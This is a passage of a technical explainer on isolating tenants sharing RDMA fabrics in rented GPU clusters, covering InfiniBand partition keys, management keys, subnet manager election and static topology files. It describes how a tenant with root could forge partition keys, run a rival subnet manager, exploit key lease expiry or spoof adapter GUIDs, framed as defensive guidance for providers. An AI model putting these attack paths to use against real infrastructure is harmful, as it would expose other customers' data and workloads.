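# Tenant isolation for RDMA in shared cloud GPU clusters

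## RDMA in a rented GPU cluster and what a neighbour might do

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a computer's network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. GPU clusters depend on it because GPUs that train a model together must exchange results at every step, and they sit idle while they wait for the network. Cloud providers rent out these clusters, often to several customers (tenants) at once. Tenant isolation refers to the measures that keep tenants apart on the network they share.

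RDMA was first used among people who trusted one another. Oracle, which rents GPU clusters built on the supercomputer network InfiniBand, describes InfiniBand as designed for systems with many users but no hostile ones, all under a single administrator. For a long time, clouds kept to that assumption by not sharing RDMA clusters between customers. In *FreeFlow*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2019) found that several data-heavy applications used RDMA only on dedicated clusters and gave it up in shared clouds. In their test, a speech-recognition model trained on two machines ran at 0.45 times the single-machine speed over ordinary TCP/IP and at 1.38 times that speed over RDMA. By October 2024, sharing was normal. In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, Patel and Nishball (2024) told new neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting GPUs) to expect several concurrent customers on any cluster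 not rented whole to a single customer for a long term.

Suppose two tenants, A and B, each rent four servers in one such cluster (A1 to A4 and B1 to B4). Each server has eight GPUs and eight 400 Gbit/s adapters, the network cards that carry out RDMA. Patel and Nishball give this as the typical layout for servers with Nvidia's H100 GPU. In Nvidia's reference design, a server's eight adapters connect to eight different switches, which a group of 32 servers shares. If A and B are placed in the same group, their servers all connect to the same eight switches.

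### One gradient, from A1 to A2

Tenant A is training a model on its 32 GPUs. Each GPU processes a different share of the data and computes a gradient, a long list of numbers giving the adjustment to each model parameter. The GPUs then sum their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, does the summing, and *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how, based on the code of version 2.19.1. One method arranges the GPUs in a ring. Each GPU passes a segment of its gradient to the next, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. A round takes 2k − 1 steps for k GPUs, so 63 for tenant A. Most of the ring's 32 links stay inside a server, but four, including the link from A1 to A2, run between servers.

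Before any data can move, software on A2 registers a buffer with A2's adapter. During registration, the operating system keeps the buffer at a fixed place in physical memory and gives the adapter a table for translating the program's addresses into physical ones. Registration also produces two memory keys. A2 uses the local key itself. The remote key, or rkey, is a 32-bit number that A2 can give to other machines so they can access the buffer over the network.

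Each end also creates a queue pair: a send queue and a receive queue, with an identifying number, from which the adapter takes its instructions directly. The software connects the queue pair on A1 to the one on A2. (NCCL in fact makes two such connections between any two GPUs that communicate, one for the bulk data and one in the opposite direction for small control messages.)

A2 now sends A1 the buffer's address and rkey. A1's software writes a work request containing the data's location and length, its destination address on A2, and the rkey. It puts the request in the send queue, then writes to the adapter's "doorbell" register to signal that a request is waiting. The adapter fetches the gradient segment from memory, splits it into packets and sends them.

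A2's adapter then makes three checks, according to *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues). The request must name an existing queue pair, its rkey must be correct for a registered region, and the address must fall inside that region. If all three checks pass, the adapter writes the data straight into A2's memory. If any fails, it drops the request without notifying the application. The whole operation is called a remote write, and it does not involve A2's processor. A1 ends the transfer with a write that carries a notification, because A2's software would not otherwise know that data had arrived. A1's adapter can also post a completion entry, which *OpenRDMA* (2026) describes as the cue for software to read the status and reclaim the request's resources.

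With GPUDirect RDMA, the adapter reads and writes GPU memory directly instead of staging every segment in the server's main memory. Patel and Nishball put the throughput of one GPU at 391 Gbit/s with GPUDirect RDMA and a companion software package, and at 80 Gbit/s without them. Newer libraries also let the GPU send data without involving the sending server's CPU. In *GPU-Initiated Communication*, Baydamirli, Ismayilov and colleagues (2026) measured GPUs that build the work request and ring the doorbell themselves. With a minimal implementation, a GPU issued an 8-byte write in 0.7 microseconds, and the write completed in 4.0.

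None of A2's three checks establishes who sent the packet. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) treats the rkey as a capability, meaning that anyone who has a valid one and the address can read or write the memory with no higher-level authentication. A leaked key, or a region registered too broadly, could therefore expose one tenant's data to another. The keys are also not hard to guess. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) found that the adapters of their day issued queue pair numbers and memory keys in predictable patterns. Software can reduce the exposure, for instance with memory windows, which grant access to a single queue pair, but Xing and colleagues found that none of the 13 publicly available RDMA systems they examined used them.

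Encryption would make isolation depend less on the keys, but standard RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) sends both headers and contents unencrypted. A tenant on ordinary adapters therefore has to rely on the network not to deliver packets to the wrong place. Encrypted RDMA is possible, since *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) adds AES encryption to a 100 Gbit/s implementation on programmable chips.

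### Around the operating system

Clouds have a well-tried way of isolating tenants on ordinary networks, but RDMA bypasses it. *CoRD* (Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2025) compares the two paths. To send a message over a normal socket, a program calls the operating system's kernel, which copies the message, splits it into packets and hands them to the network card. Every packet passes through software on the host, so a firewall there can drop it. With RDMA, the program calls the kernel only during setup, to register memory and create queue pairs. It then uses the adapter directly, so the kernel has to leave security to the adapter.

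RDMA traffic also bypasses the software switch, the program on each host that connects virtual machines or containers to the cloud's network. It travels between memory and the adapter over the server's internal PCIe bus. All of a tenant's TCP/IP traffic passes through the switch, and Kim and colleagues give this as the reason clouds can enforce their policies there. Xing and colleagues point out that remote reads and writes also leave no trace in the auditing systems that servers normally rely on to reconstruct an attack.

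Planeta and colleagues put the kernel back in the RDMA data path, and argue that bypassing it matters less than people think. Their modified system ran one application up to 24% slower than normal RDMA, but let them speed up another by up to 10%. This approach suits a provider who runs the kernel, but not one who rents out whole servers, because there the tenant controls the kernel, and tenant B can remove any firewall that runs on B1. Such a provider would have to enforce separation in the adapter or the switches even if RDMA didn't bypass the operating system.

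### Which network

A GPU server sits on several networks, and RDMA between servers uses only one of them.

The front-end network is ordinary Ethernet. It connects A's servers to the internet, to storage and to the software that schedules jobs, at something like 200 to 400 Gbit/s per server. The back-end network, or fabric, joins the GPU servers to each other and carries the gradients. It runs over InfiniBand or RoCE, and with eight adapters per server it offers 3,200 Gbit/s. Then there is the accelerator interconnect, of which Nvidia's NVLink is the best-known example. It lets GPUs load from and store to each other's memory within a server or, on some platforms, across a few of them. In A's and B's servers NVLink ends at the chassis, so the two tenants share none of it. (Patel and Nishball also count a management network, which operators use to reinstall machines and read fan speeds. Oracle's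 list leaves that one out and includes the accelerator interconnect.)

Separating tenants on the front-end network is a familiar problem with established tools, such as VLANs. The difficulties above arise in the back-end fabric, and from here on "the fabric" means only that network.

### What a tenant rents

How much B can do to A depends on what B has rented. There are three common forms.

| Rental form | What the tenant controls | What it shares with neighbours | Where the provider can still enforce separation |
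|---|---|---|---|
| Container on a shared host | Its own programs, often with root inside the container | The host's kernel, the adapter, the fabric | Host kernel, adapter, switches |
| Virtual machine with a virtual function | The guest's kernel and drivers, and a restricted copy of the adapter | The adapter, if the server has several guests; the fabric | Hypervisor, the adapter's main controls, switches |
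| Whole bare-metal server | The operating system and the adapter, as root | The fabric; the server itself, but only in succession | Adapter firmware, switches, fabric management |

Containers share the most. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case on a 100 Gbit/s adapter in which one tenant's steady sending rate fell from about 91.5 to 3.3 Gbit/s after a neighbour on the same host opened 100 queue pairs and sent tiny messages through them. The link still had spare capacity, with total traffic settling at about 38 Gbit/s. The neighbour had pushed the first tenant's connection data out of the adapter's small on-chip memory, so the adapter had to fetch it again from the host for each packet. The kernel did not prevent this because it records the creation of each queue pair but not how much of the adapter's memory each tenant occupies. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes similar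 attacks on an adapter's processing units as well as its caches.

A virtual machine has a kernel of its own, and the provider gives it a slice of the adapter through SR-IOV virtual functions, a hardware feature by which one physical card appears as several. This is a stronger boundary than a container's in most respects. For the adapter it's less clear. Wang and colleagues leave such machines out of what their software can protect, because the guest's commands to the adapter never pass through software on the host, and so there is nowhere to put a check. Lu, Gao and colleagues, in *Alibaba Stellar*, report trouble from production: containers on a server shared one set of forwarding rules inside the adapter, and one tenant's ordinary TCP traffic could slow another's RDMA. (Alibaba's "secure containers" each run in a small virtual machine, so despite the name they belong here. Its inference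 servers can hold over 100 of them.)

For training, neither kind of sharing is usual. Patel and Nishball write that the smallest unit of rental for these H100 servers is one whole server, so each machine has one customer, with or without a virtual machine. They call bare metal common but favour virtual machines because a provider can replace a broken server faster. When tenants rent whole servers, the adapter-sharing attack that Wang and colleagues reproduced has no target, because no other tenant uses the same card. But a bare-metal tenant has root access to the adapter itself, which leaves the provider only the controls that root can't reach. By default, A and B each rent four whole servers and share only the fabric.

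### The neighbour

Tenant B is a customer with root on the machines it rents. It can replace the drivers, send packets with any contents it likes, and keep trying attacks for as long as it pays for the machines. It has no physical access to the data centre and none of the provider's credentials.

This is a stronger attacker than some of the literature assumes. Wang and colleagues allow a tenant root inside its container, but they describe their system as a way to contain resource use, not as a security boundary. Xing and colleagues start with an attacker who can only run RDMA programs, and treat one with root on a bare-metal machine, who can forge packets, as the next level up. They also consider an attacker who has already broken into one of the victim's machines. B has no such access. Someone who controls A3 is already inside A's share of the fabric, and no separation between tenants would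 keep them out. A dishonest provider, or an intruder who controls the switches, is also a separate problem.

Seven properties together would make A safe from B. Most of them either hold or don't on a given cluster, but how much B can slow A down or infer about A's activity is a matter of degree.

1. No packet of B's reaches A's adapters, and none of A's reaches B's. This is stricter than saying that B can't read A's memory, and it has to be, given how little the memory keys protect. On InfiniBand, partitions exist to provide it.

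2. B cannot pass off one of its ports as A's. If the provider keeps a list of which ports belong to A, the list is only as good as the identifiers on it, and Oracle found that a tenant with root can change the 64-bit identifier of an InfiniBand adapter.

3. B cannot change how the fabric is configured. An InfiniBand fabric has a controller, the subnet manager, that programs switches and adapters over the same links the tenants use, so B's machines could in principle send such commands too. On its RoCE clusters Oracle keeps the control systems off the fabric.

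4. B cannot learn the names of A's machines, how many there are or how they connect. Patel and Nishball have seen this fail: at some neoclouds they tested, badly configured partitions let one customer's users see other customers' machines on the InfiniBand network.

5. B cannot slow A down. Whole-server rental removes the contest for a shared adapter but not the one for shared switches and links, and Patel and Nishball think that noisy neighbours will always exist without physical separation.

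6. B cannot work out what A is doing. Even if B never receives one of A's packets, it can time its own, and a delay at a shared switch may be a sign that A is busy. Wang and colleagues set such side channels aside as a separate class of threat.

7. Nothing stays on the hardware for the next tenant. When A gives up A1 and B rents it, A's data should be gone. The reverse case is arguably worse, since B has had root on a machine that A may get next, and an adapter holds firmware that outlasts a reinstalled operating system. Oracle's adapters accept only signed firmware, which closes one way of leaving something behind.

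## InfiniBand partition keys

On InfiniBand, providers use partitions, groups of ports that may communicate with each other, to keep tenant B's packets away from tenant A's adapters. Every data packet has a 16-bit partition key (P_Key) in its header, and every port has a table of the keys it may use. Adapters and switches check the packet's key against the table and drop packets that don't match. RDMAmojo's *Partition Key (P_Key)* (2014) likens partitions to Ethernet's virtual LANs but calls them a little more powerful. The main addition is that a port can be a full or limited member.

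### The key and the matching rule

The low 15 bits of a partition key give the partition's number. The top bit gives the membership type, 1 for full and 0 for limited. A full member of partition 0x0101 therefore has the key 0x8101 in its table, and a limited member has 0x0101.

Two limited members can't talk to each other, but every other pairing within a partition can. To write this as a formula, let n(p) be the number in the low 15 bits of a key p, and m(p) its top bit. A packet with key p matches a receiver with key q if

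$$n(p) = n(q) \neq 0 \quad \text{and} \quad m(p) + m(q) \geq 1$$

The number can't be zero because zero marks an empty table entry.

Limited membership is useful for shared services. Suppose the provider attaches a storage server to the fabric, gives it the key 0x8200, and gives A's and B's machines 0x0200. Both tenants can then reach the storage server, but they can't reach each other through that partition. The subnet manager, the software that configures the fabric, is also a shared service. It communicates with every port through a default partition, numbered 0x7FFF.

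Fifteen bits allow 32,768 partition numbers. Excluding zero and the default leaves 32,766 for tenants, the range 0x1 to 0x7FFE in Nvidia's *Configuring Partition Keys (PKEYs)*. Oracle's *Understand Partition Keys* gives 32,767 because it includes the default. A provider is unlikely to run out. The sample configuration in Nvidia's *Infiniband Runbook*, written for multi-tenant sites, sets aside only 2,048.

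### How a tenant's ports get their keys

When A rents its four servers, the provider's control software has to turn the rental into table entries on 32 adapters. Oracle has described how its cloud does this, and Nvidia's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* covers the same job for NICo, Nvidia's software for running a bare-metal cloud. The steps are much the same:

1. The control software takes a free key from its pool, say 0x0101.
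2. It looks up the GUIDs (64-bit hardware identifiers) of the 32 adapters in A1 to A4 and registers them with the subnet manager as members of 0x0101.
3. The subnet manager writes 0x8101 into each adapter's table. It also writes the adapter's keys into the table of the switch port at the other end of the cable, provided that switch enforcement is on.
4. The control software reads the memberships back. NICo reports A's servers as ready only when they match what A ordered.

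Oracle allocates one partition key per compute cluster, while the control software in Armada's *InfiniBand Overview* allocates one per tenant. Under NICo, tenants create their own partitions, typically one per workload. They can request a specific key, but NICo rejects any that is already in use.

That refusal matters because the subnet manager merges two definitions that have the same key, according to Nvidia's *Partitioning*, part of the manual for its Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). An operator who typed 0x0101 for both A and B would put them in one partition, even if the definitions had different names. Forgetting to state the membership type is a safer mistake, because the ports become limited members and can't talk to each other, which A would soon notice.

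To correct mistakes made later, NICo compares the actual memberships with the intended ones every 60 seconds, adds missing ports and removes ports that don't belong. If someone manually added one of B's ports to A's partition in UFM, the error should last about a minute. But NICo corrects memberships only for keys in its own pool, so a wrong membership under any other key could persist.

When A gives its servers back, the process runs in reverse. NICo does not release a server to another tenant until it has confirmed that the old partition entries are gone. One weakness is that assignment identifies A's machines by their GUIDs, which a tenant with root can change.

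### A packet's route through the checks

When A1's software set up the queue pair that sends the gradient segment to A2, it chose position 1 in the adapter's key table rather than a key. That position contains 0x8101, so the adapter puts 0x8101 in the packet. B1's software also chooses a position, but no position in B1's table contains A's key.

The packet next reaches the switch port connected to A1's adapter. If enforcement is on, the switch looks for the packet's key in that port's table and drops the packet if the key isn't there. The switch can check again at the port where the packet leaves. Oracle's switches check at both ports and notify the subnet manager when they drop a packet over a mismatched key, which raises an alert.

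At A2, the adapter compares the packet's key with the receiving queue pair's key. According to RDMAmojo, if the two don't match, the adapter silently drops the packet and leaves the queue pair's state unchanged. Adapters that support it also count the violation.

If B1 managed to send a packet with the forged key 0x8101, the packet would pass the check at A2 because the key would match. The provider also cannot rely on keeping the key secret from B, because packets carry it unencrypted and there are only 32,766 possible values. The provider therefore has to catch forged keys at B's end of the fabric.

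B1's adapter is the first place to catch the packet, but B has root on that machine. Oracle relies on signed firmware to keep B from replacing the code that does the check. That may well be enough, but a flaw in the firmware could let B bypass it. The switch is a better place because the provider controls it and B can't log in. The switch port's table lists the partition keys allowed on B1's cable. 0x8101 is not among them, so the switch can drop the packet regardless of what else B1 writes in the header. Dropping it there also keeps it from using capacity deeper in the fabric.

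An exit check can't replace the entry check. A forged packet with the key 0x8101 would pass the exit check at A2's switch port for the same reason it would pass the check at A2's adapter. Rosenstock (2007), commenting on a patch to the open-source subnet manager OpenSM, called checking on entry more useful and thought that checking on exit added little once packets were checked on entry.

Partition enforcement is optional in switches. IETF's *InfiniBand Partitioning* lists partition checks as required in adapters and optional in switches and routers. Nvidia's *Subnet Manager*, a section of its switch manual, also treats them as optional in switches. In OpenSM, operators control switch enforcement with `part_enforce`, which can be `both`, `in`, `out` or `off`. The configuration file that AlmaLinux distributes uses the default, `both`.

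Even `both` doesn't guarantee that every port checks. The source code of OpenSM shows two exceptions:

- If a switch reports no capacity for enforcement, OpenSM skips it without logging an error.
- If an adapter has more keys than the switch port's table can hold, OpenSM turns enforcement off for that port.

Rosenstock (2011) argued for turning enforcement off when the table would be truncated, presumably because an incomplete table would block legitimate traffic. That is sensible in a trusted cluster but unsafe against B, because B's port would then accept any key. A's and B's ports need only two entries each, so they are unlikely to overflow a table. Still, an operator would do better to read the enforcement state from the switch ports than to trust the configuration file.

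### Tenants A and B in hexadecimal

Suppose the provider gives partition 0x0101 to A and 0x0102 to B, and makes every tenant port a limited member of the default partition. The tables then look like this:

| Port | Position 0 | Position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each adapter in A1 to A4 | 0x7FFF | 0x8101 |
| Each adapter in B1 to B4 | 0x7FFF | 0x8102 |
| Subnet manager | 0xFFFF | empty |

Now suppose the provider leaves the default partition in full mode instead. Position 0 contains 0xFFFF on every port, and position 1 stays as it was. The results differ for only one kind of packet:

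| Packet | Default partition limited | Default partition full |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A2, both using A's partition | Passes: 0x8101 matches 0x8101 | Passes: 0x8101 matches 0x8101 |
| B1 to A2, each using its own tenant's partition | Dropped: 0x8102 and 0x8101 have different numbers | Dropped: 0x8102 and 0x8101 have different numbers |
| B1 to A2, both using the default partition | Dropped: 0x7FFF and 0x7FFF include no full member | **Passes: 0xFFFF matches 0xFFFF** |
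| Subnet manager to A2 | Passes: 0xFFFF matches 0x7FFF | Passes: 0xFFFF matches 0xFFFF |
| B1 to A2, with a forged 0x8101 | Dropped at B1's switch port if entry checks are on; otherwise passes | Dropped at B1's switch port if entry checks are on; otherwise passes |

In full mode, B can reach A even though the tenants' own partitions, 0x0101 and 0x0102, are correct. An operator who inspected only those two partitions would miss the problem.

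How much B can reach depends on A's software. Queue pairs that use position 1 still reject B's packets. But OpenSM normally puts the default key at position 0, so a program that leaves the position at zero uses the default partition. In limited mode, such a program fails immediately because A1 can't reach A2 through the default partition either, so A has to fix it. In full mode, the program works normally, and A has no reason to suspect that its queue pairs are open to B.

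According to the manual for Nvidia's UFM software, all adapter ports join the default partition as full members unless the operator changes this. Nvidia's *Partition*, in the command guide for its UFM appliance, gives the same default. If OpenSM's partition file exists but has no rule for the default partition, OpenSM makes every port except its own a limited member. If the file is missing or unreadable, it makes every port a full member, so losing that file could let all ports on the fabric communicate with each other.

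The remedy is to set `default_membership = limited`. Nvidia's *Practical Guidelines* recommends this setting, the runbook requires it for multi-tenant sites, and NICo raises a security alert if it finds a port with full membership. Oracle also runs its default partition in limited mode.

In June 2026, Nvidia announced security profiles for UFM that configure tenant isolation with one selection, and conceded that customers underuse InfiniBand's security features because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. UFM can also check a cloud's partition settings and report errors, according to Nvidia's *Security Tab*.

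Limited mode also depends on the top bit of the packet's key. If B1 could send a packet marked 0xFFFF, it would look like a full member, and A2's 0x7FFF would match. The entry switch has to block that packet, but it can't use the ordinary matching rule, because that rule would reject a limited port's correct 0x7FFF against the 0x7FFF in the switch's table and accept a forged 0xFFFF.

OpenSM's developers ran into the first half of this problem in 2007, when Yevgeny Kliteynik proposed turning off entry checks because they would drop valid packets from limited members. Rosenstock at first thought the switch port would need a full-member key, then corrected himself and wrote that a limited key was enough. So the entry check must use some other comparison. Oracle says its switches refuse any packet that deviates from the port's programmed entries, which would stop the forged 0xFFFF. Nvidia's *Security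 in InfiniBand* says that a switch port passes only what its host may send, but it gives only the ordinary rule for comparing keys. A provider whose tenants have root access should probably test this case on its own switches.

### What partitions leave open

Partition checks don't apply to subnet management packets, which the subnet manager uses to configure ports. According to O'Reilly's *The SMI and Partitions*, the interface that handles these packets counts as a member of every partition, so it doesn't check their keys. Some such exemption is needed because the subnet manager must be able to reach a port before it has written that port's partition key table. However, the exemption means that correct partitions don't stop B1 from sending configuration commands to A2's adapter or to a switch. To prevent that, the provider needs other controls, chiefly the management key (M_Key), which a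 port can require before it accepts such a command. According to Nvidia's security guide, the exemption covers only subnet management packets, so other management traffic still needs a matching partition key.

Partitions also don't protect a tenant's machines from one another. A1 to A4 are all full members of 0x0101, so the other three machines' only protection against an intruder on A3 is the memory keys, which can be guessed, and, for datagram traffic, a queue key that the receiving adapter checks on each packet. Tenant A could put separate workloads in separate partitions so that an intruder in one couldn't reach the others, but it can't divide a single training job this way because the machines have to exchange gradients.

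A partition key also doesn't hide a packet's contents. Nvidia wrote in an earlier post on the same features, *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, that InfiniBand's keys "don't encrypt data". The latest version of the standard, Release 2.0 of July 2025, doesn't seem to change this. The new features listed in the InfiniBand Trade Association's *What's new* (2025) include a security scheme for packets that probe the state of the network, but no encryption of payloads.

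Encryption is awkward to add to InfiniBand. *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption* (Diamond, 2022) explains that many established tools encrypt traffic in the operating system's network software, which InfiniBand bypasses, so InfiniBand would need replacements built for it. Without encryption, tenant B can read any of tenant A's packets that a mistake in the tables lets through.

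Nvidia wrote in its June 2026 announcement, describing the profile that turns on partition keys, that tenants on a shared fabric are "cryptographically and logically separated at the hardware level". The word "cryptographically" is hard to defend. To enforce partitions, the hardware compares two 16-bit numbers that aren't secret, and it uses no cipher or signature. Nvidia's own security guide describes InfiniBand's keys as access tokens that are "not involved in cryptographic operations", which is correct for partition keys.

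Nvidia may have had the M_Key in mind, since it mentions the key in the same passage as protecting the partition tables. The M_Key is at least meant to be secret, and a hardened version of the profile generates it from a random seed. But a port only compares it with a stored value, as it would a password, and the guide's sentence applies to it too. The separation is logical, as Nvidia says, but not cryptographic, which matters to a customer whose contracts or regulators require encryption in transit. Partition keys don't meet that requirement, so A would have to encrypt its data before handing it to the adapter.

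## Protecting the InfiniBand subnet manager and port identities

The subnet manager writes the partition tables that keep tenant B away from tenant A. If B could write to those tables, replace the manager, or pass off one of its ports as A's, the partition checks would work as designed and still let B in. Oracle's *InfiniBand Security*, a short list of guidelines for its servers, warns that partitioning "does not protect an InfiniBand fabric". In a bare-metal cloud, the least secure host probably belongs to a customer, and the same guidelines warn that a fabric is only as secure as that host.

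### How a manager takes control

When a fabric starts up, its ports have no addresses and its switches have no forwarding tables. The subnet manager therefore sends its first packets with a list of the switch ports they should pass through, a method called directed routing. Every switch and adapter runs an agent that answers these packets. According to Nvidia's security guide, the manager uses the answers to discover the topology. It next gives each port a local identifier (LID), the address that packets use within the fabric, and works out the routes. It then keeps sweeping the fabric for changes, such as rebooted machines and failed links.

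The manager does all this with subnet management packets, which go to queue pair 0 on each port. Directed routing of these packets doesn't depend on the sender, so B1 could in principle reach A2's adapter, or any switch, without using the forwarding tables. Schmitt, Graham and colleagues (2019) call this a negative but necessary feature in *Vulnerability Assessment of InfiniBand Networking*.

A fabric can have several subnet managers, but only one can be active. They all start in discovery mode. When they find each other, the one with the highest priority setting becomes the master, and the lowest GUID breaks a tie. The others stand by, check that the master still answers, and take over if it doesn't. On its own, this election doesn't require proof that a manager belongs to the provider. OpenSM is open source, so B can run a copy on B1 with any priority.

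Schmitt and colleagues tested a takeover on a small network of three computers and one switch. They used a standard diagnostic tool, running on a computer that wasn't the master subnet manager, to cut the master off so that a standby would replace it. The process took about ten seconds. They didn't build a malicious manager, and they don't report setting any management keys, so the test probably represents an unprotected fabric.

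### Forged configuration

The defence against forged configuration is the M_Key, a 64-bit value that the manager stores in each adapter port and each switch. A device drops any configuration packet that carries the wrong key and can send the manager an alert, which InfiniBand calls a trap.

How much this protects depends on a setting called the protection level. Nvidia's *Appendix* on security features, in the UFM manual, defines three levels:

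| Level | Reading settings without the key | Does a read reveal the key? | Changing settings without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works | Yes | Fails |
| 1 | Works | No, the port reports zero | Fails |
| 2 | Fails | No | Fails |

Level 0 offers almost no protection against B. B1 needs the key to change A2's partition table, but it can get the key by querying A2's adapter for its port information.

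Level 1 fixes that vulnerability but still lets B map the fabric. In *InfiniBand Primer and Basic Fabric Attacks*, Warren (2012) ran a standard discovery tool on a test fabric and got the name and GUID of each host attached to the switch. A would want to keep that information from B, so a shared fabric needs level 2.

The UFM manual gives a key of zero and level 0 as the defaults, and says operators must set a random key to turn on the check. An operator who set a key but forgot the level could end up with a key that every port reveals on request. Nvidia's practical guidelines say the manager raises the level to 2 whenever a key is enabled, but the manual describes this only for per-port keys, so setting the level explicitly would be safer.

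A random M_Key is far too long to guess. In another of their tests, Schmitt and colleagues sent up to 582,000 packets a second from two computers. If B could try keys at that rate, finding one would take on average

$$\frac{2^{63}}{582{,}000\ \text{per second}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}\ \text{seconds} \approx 500{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Modern hardware is faster, but even with a thousandfold speedup, guessing the key would take 500 years, and the wrong guesses would set off alerts. The realistic dangers are that the key expires, leaks or isn't random.

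InfiniBand keys have a lease period so that the provider can't lock itself out. Without one, if the manager's host failed and the keys were lost, a replacement manager couldn't configure any port. When a device receives a packet with the wrong key, it alerts the manager and waits. If the manager doesn't respond before the lease period ends, the device stops requiring the key, and a new manager can take control of the device. Nvidia recommends a lease period of 60 seconds. If it is set to zero, the protection never expires.

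The device cannot tell a replacement manager from B. If the provider's manager were down for more than a minute, B1 could send a packet with the wrong key to start the lease countdown, and B could configure the port once the lease ran out. Setting the lease period to zero removes this risk, but the provider then can't use lease expiry to recover ports whose keys it has lost. The provider has less need to choose between the two if a standby manager already has the keys, or if tenants' machines can't send subnet management packets at all. Nvidia's adapters can block these packets with a firewall in their firmware.

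A leaked M_Key is most serious when every device has the same one, which Oracle describes as the practice in most InfiniBand installations. The adapters B rents contain that key, and if B obtained it from one of them, it could reconfigure the whole fabric. Schmitt and colleagues mention an older concern that InfiniBand's keys cross the network as plain text. They captured traffic at an adapter and read the packet headers, but they don't report capturing an M_Key that way.

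If each port had its own M_Key, the same leak would let B change only the adapter whose key leaked. B could add A's partition key to B1's table but not to the switch port's table, which a different M_Key protects, so the port's entry checks would still stop the packets.

OpenSM calculates each per-port key by hashing the port's GUID together with a seed. The seed must be secret because GUIDs aren't. If the operator turns on per-port keys without choosing a seed, OpenSM uses 1, according to the UFM manual. Every port would then have a different key, but anyone who knew the hash function could calculate it. Nvidia's runbook for multi-tenant sites turns on per-port keys and level 2, but its sample settings don't include a seed. The practical guidelines tell the operator to enter a random seed or have the manager generate one.

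Operators can also avoid a weak seed by turning on regular key changes. The manager then generates the keys at random and ignores any configured seed. Nvidia recommends changing the keys every 24 hours and sets a minimum interval of 10 minutes.

OpenSM also keeps all of these keys in files on its own host, along with lists of the devices they belong to, according to Nvidia's *InfiniBand Security*, a page in the manual for its diagnostic tool ibdiagnet. Anyone who can read those files can configure the fabric. An intruder with UFM's administrator account wouldn't need the keys, because UFM lets an administrator put a port in any partition. The runbook has operators replace a six-digit default password, but the new one can be as short as four characters. Its sample access token is valid for ten years. It also describes how to use client certificates instead, which seems the better choice for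 an account this powerful.

### A rival manager

If B starts a subnet manager on B1 with the highest possible priority, that manager could become the master under the election rules alone.

The provider can prevent this with an SM_Key, a 64-bit number that it gives to all its own managers. When UFM's manager finds another manager on the fabric, it compares that manager's SM_Key with its own. If the keys differ, it ignores the other manager and logs it. The provider can also list the GUIDs of the machines that may run a manager. The master then ignores takeover requests from any other machine.

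The list would be weak on its own because a tenant with root can change its GUID. The SM_Key doesn't have that problem, but it has to be random. Nvidia's runbook generates one by joining four numbers from Bash's `$RANDOM` variable. Each number has only 15 random bits, so the key has at most 60 random bits instead of 64. It would still be hard to guess, but Bash's generator isn't meant for producing secrets, and a cryptographic one would be just as easy to use.

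The SM_Key and the list only keep the provider's manager from ceding the master role to B's manager. They don't stop B's manager from sending commands directly to switches and adapters, so the provider still needs M_Keys to make the devices reject those commands. But if all the provider's managers are down, any port whose M_Key lease has run out could accept commands from B's manager, regardless of the SM_Key or priority settings.

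### A spoofed GUID

The subnet manager assigns partition membership by GUID, so if B1's adapter reported A2's GUID, the manager could treat it as A2's adapter and write A's key into B1's table. Worse, the manager would write the same key into the table of B1's switch port, and the entry check would then let B's packets through.

Nvidia says in its security guide that devices store their GUIDs in flash memory and that the subnet manager shouldn't trust the GUID an untrusted adapter reports. Oracle's finding that root can change the GUID supports this advice. Nvidia was more confident in its post on multilayered security, where it wrote that hard-coded GUIDs make spoofing "nearly impossible".

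In 2012, Warren showed that one machine could assume the InfiniBand identity of another that was offline. He took a victim machine offline, reprogrammed a second machine's adapter with the victim's GUID, and rebooted the second machine. OpenSM accepted the impostor and gave it the victim's LID. When Warren repeated the test with the victim online, OpenSM detected the duplicate and logged a fatal error.

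Schmitt and colleagues thought the offline test was not very realistic, because an attacker would first have to shut the victim down. This is less of an obstacle in a rented cluster, because servers go offline for reboots and repairs, and B can wait for that to happen as long as it keeps paying.

If A2 is online, duplicate detection prevents B from taking over its identity, but the manager can't determine which of the two ports with the same GUID is genuine. Nvidia's manager leaves devices with duplicate GUIDs unconfigured, and Oracle says that it would disable both adapters. B could therefore disconnect A2's adapter from the fabric by copying its GUID, which could stall A's ring and therefore the whole training job.

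The solution is to tie each GUID to a particular switch port. B can change what its adapter reports but can't move the cable. The provider gives the manager a static topology file that describes every link in the fabric. For A2 and B1, two of the entries might look like this:

| Switch | Switch port | Expected neighbour | Neighbour's port | Neighbour's type | Link state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
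| Switch 1 | 5 | GUID of A2's first adapter | 1 | Adapter | Active |
| Switch 1 | 9 | GUID of B1's first adapter | 1 | Adapter | Active |

If B1's adapter reports A2's GUID, the manager finds that GUID on port 9, where the file lists B1's. In Oracle's design, the manager disables port 9 and leaves port 5 alone, so B loses its own connection and A2 keeps running. The type column guards against a related attack, in which an adapter claims to be a switch and gives the manager false information about the fabric.

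Warren recommended recording which switch port each GUID was on and watching for changes, and noted that hardly anyone discussed this. With a static topology file, the subnet manager enforces that record, so an administrator doesn't have to spot changes in a log.

The file protects A only if it is accurate. When a technician replaces an adapter, the provider has to update the file or the new adapter won't work, so a missed update is easy to notice. An error made when the provider creates the file could be harder to notice. UFM can generate the file by scanning the fabric, but a scan would presumably record whatever GUIDs the adapters report, including a false one. The provider should scan before any tenant gets root access, or check the result against its own inventory.

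The file can also be configured too loosely to stop adapters from posing as switches. The runbook's sample does this by setting the type column to "Any" for every link. The runbook requires the management keys but presents the file as optional, and Nvidia's practical guidelines list the file as defence in depth. The file seems necessary when tenants have root, because the keys don't establish which adapter is which.

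### Queries and floods

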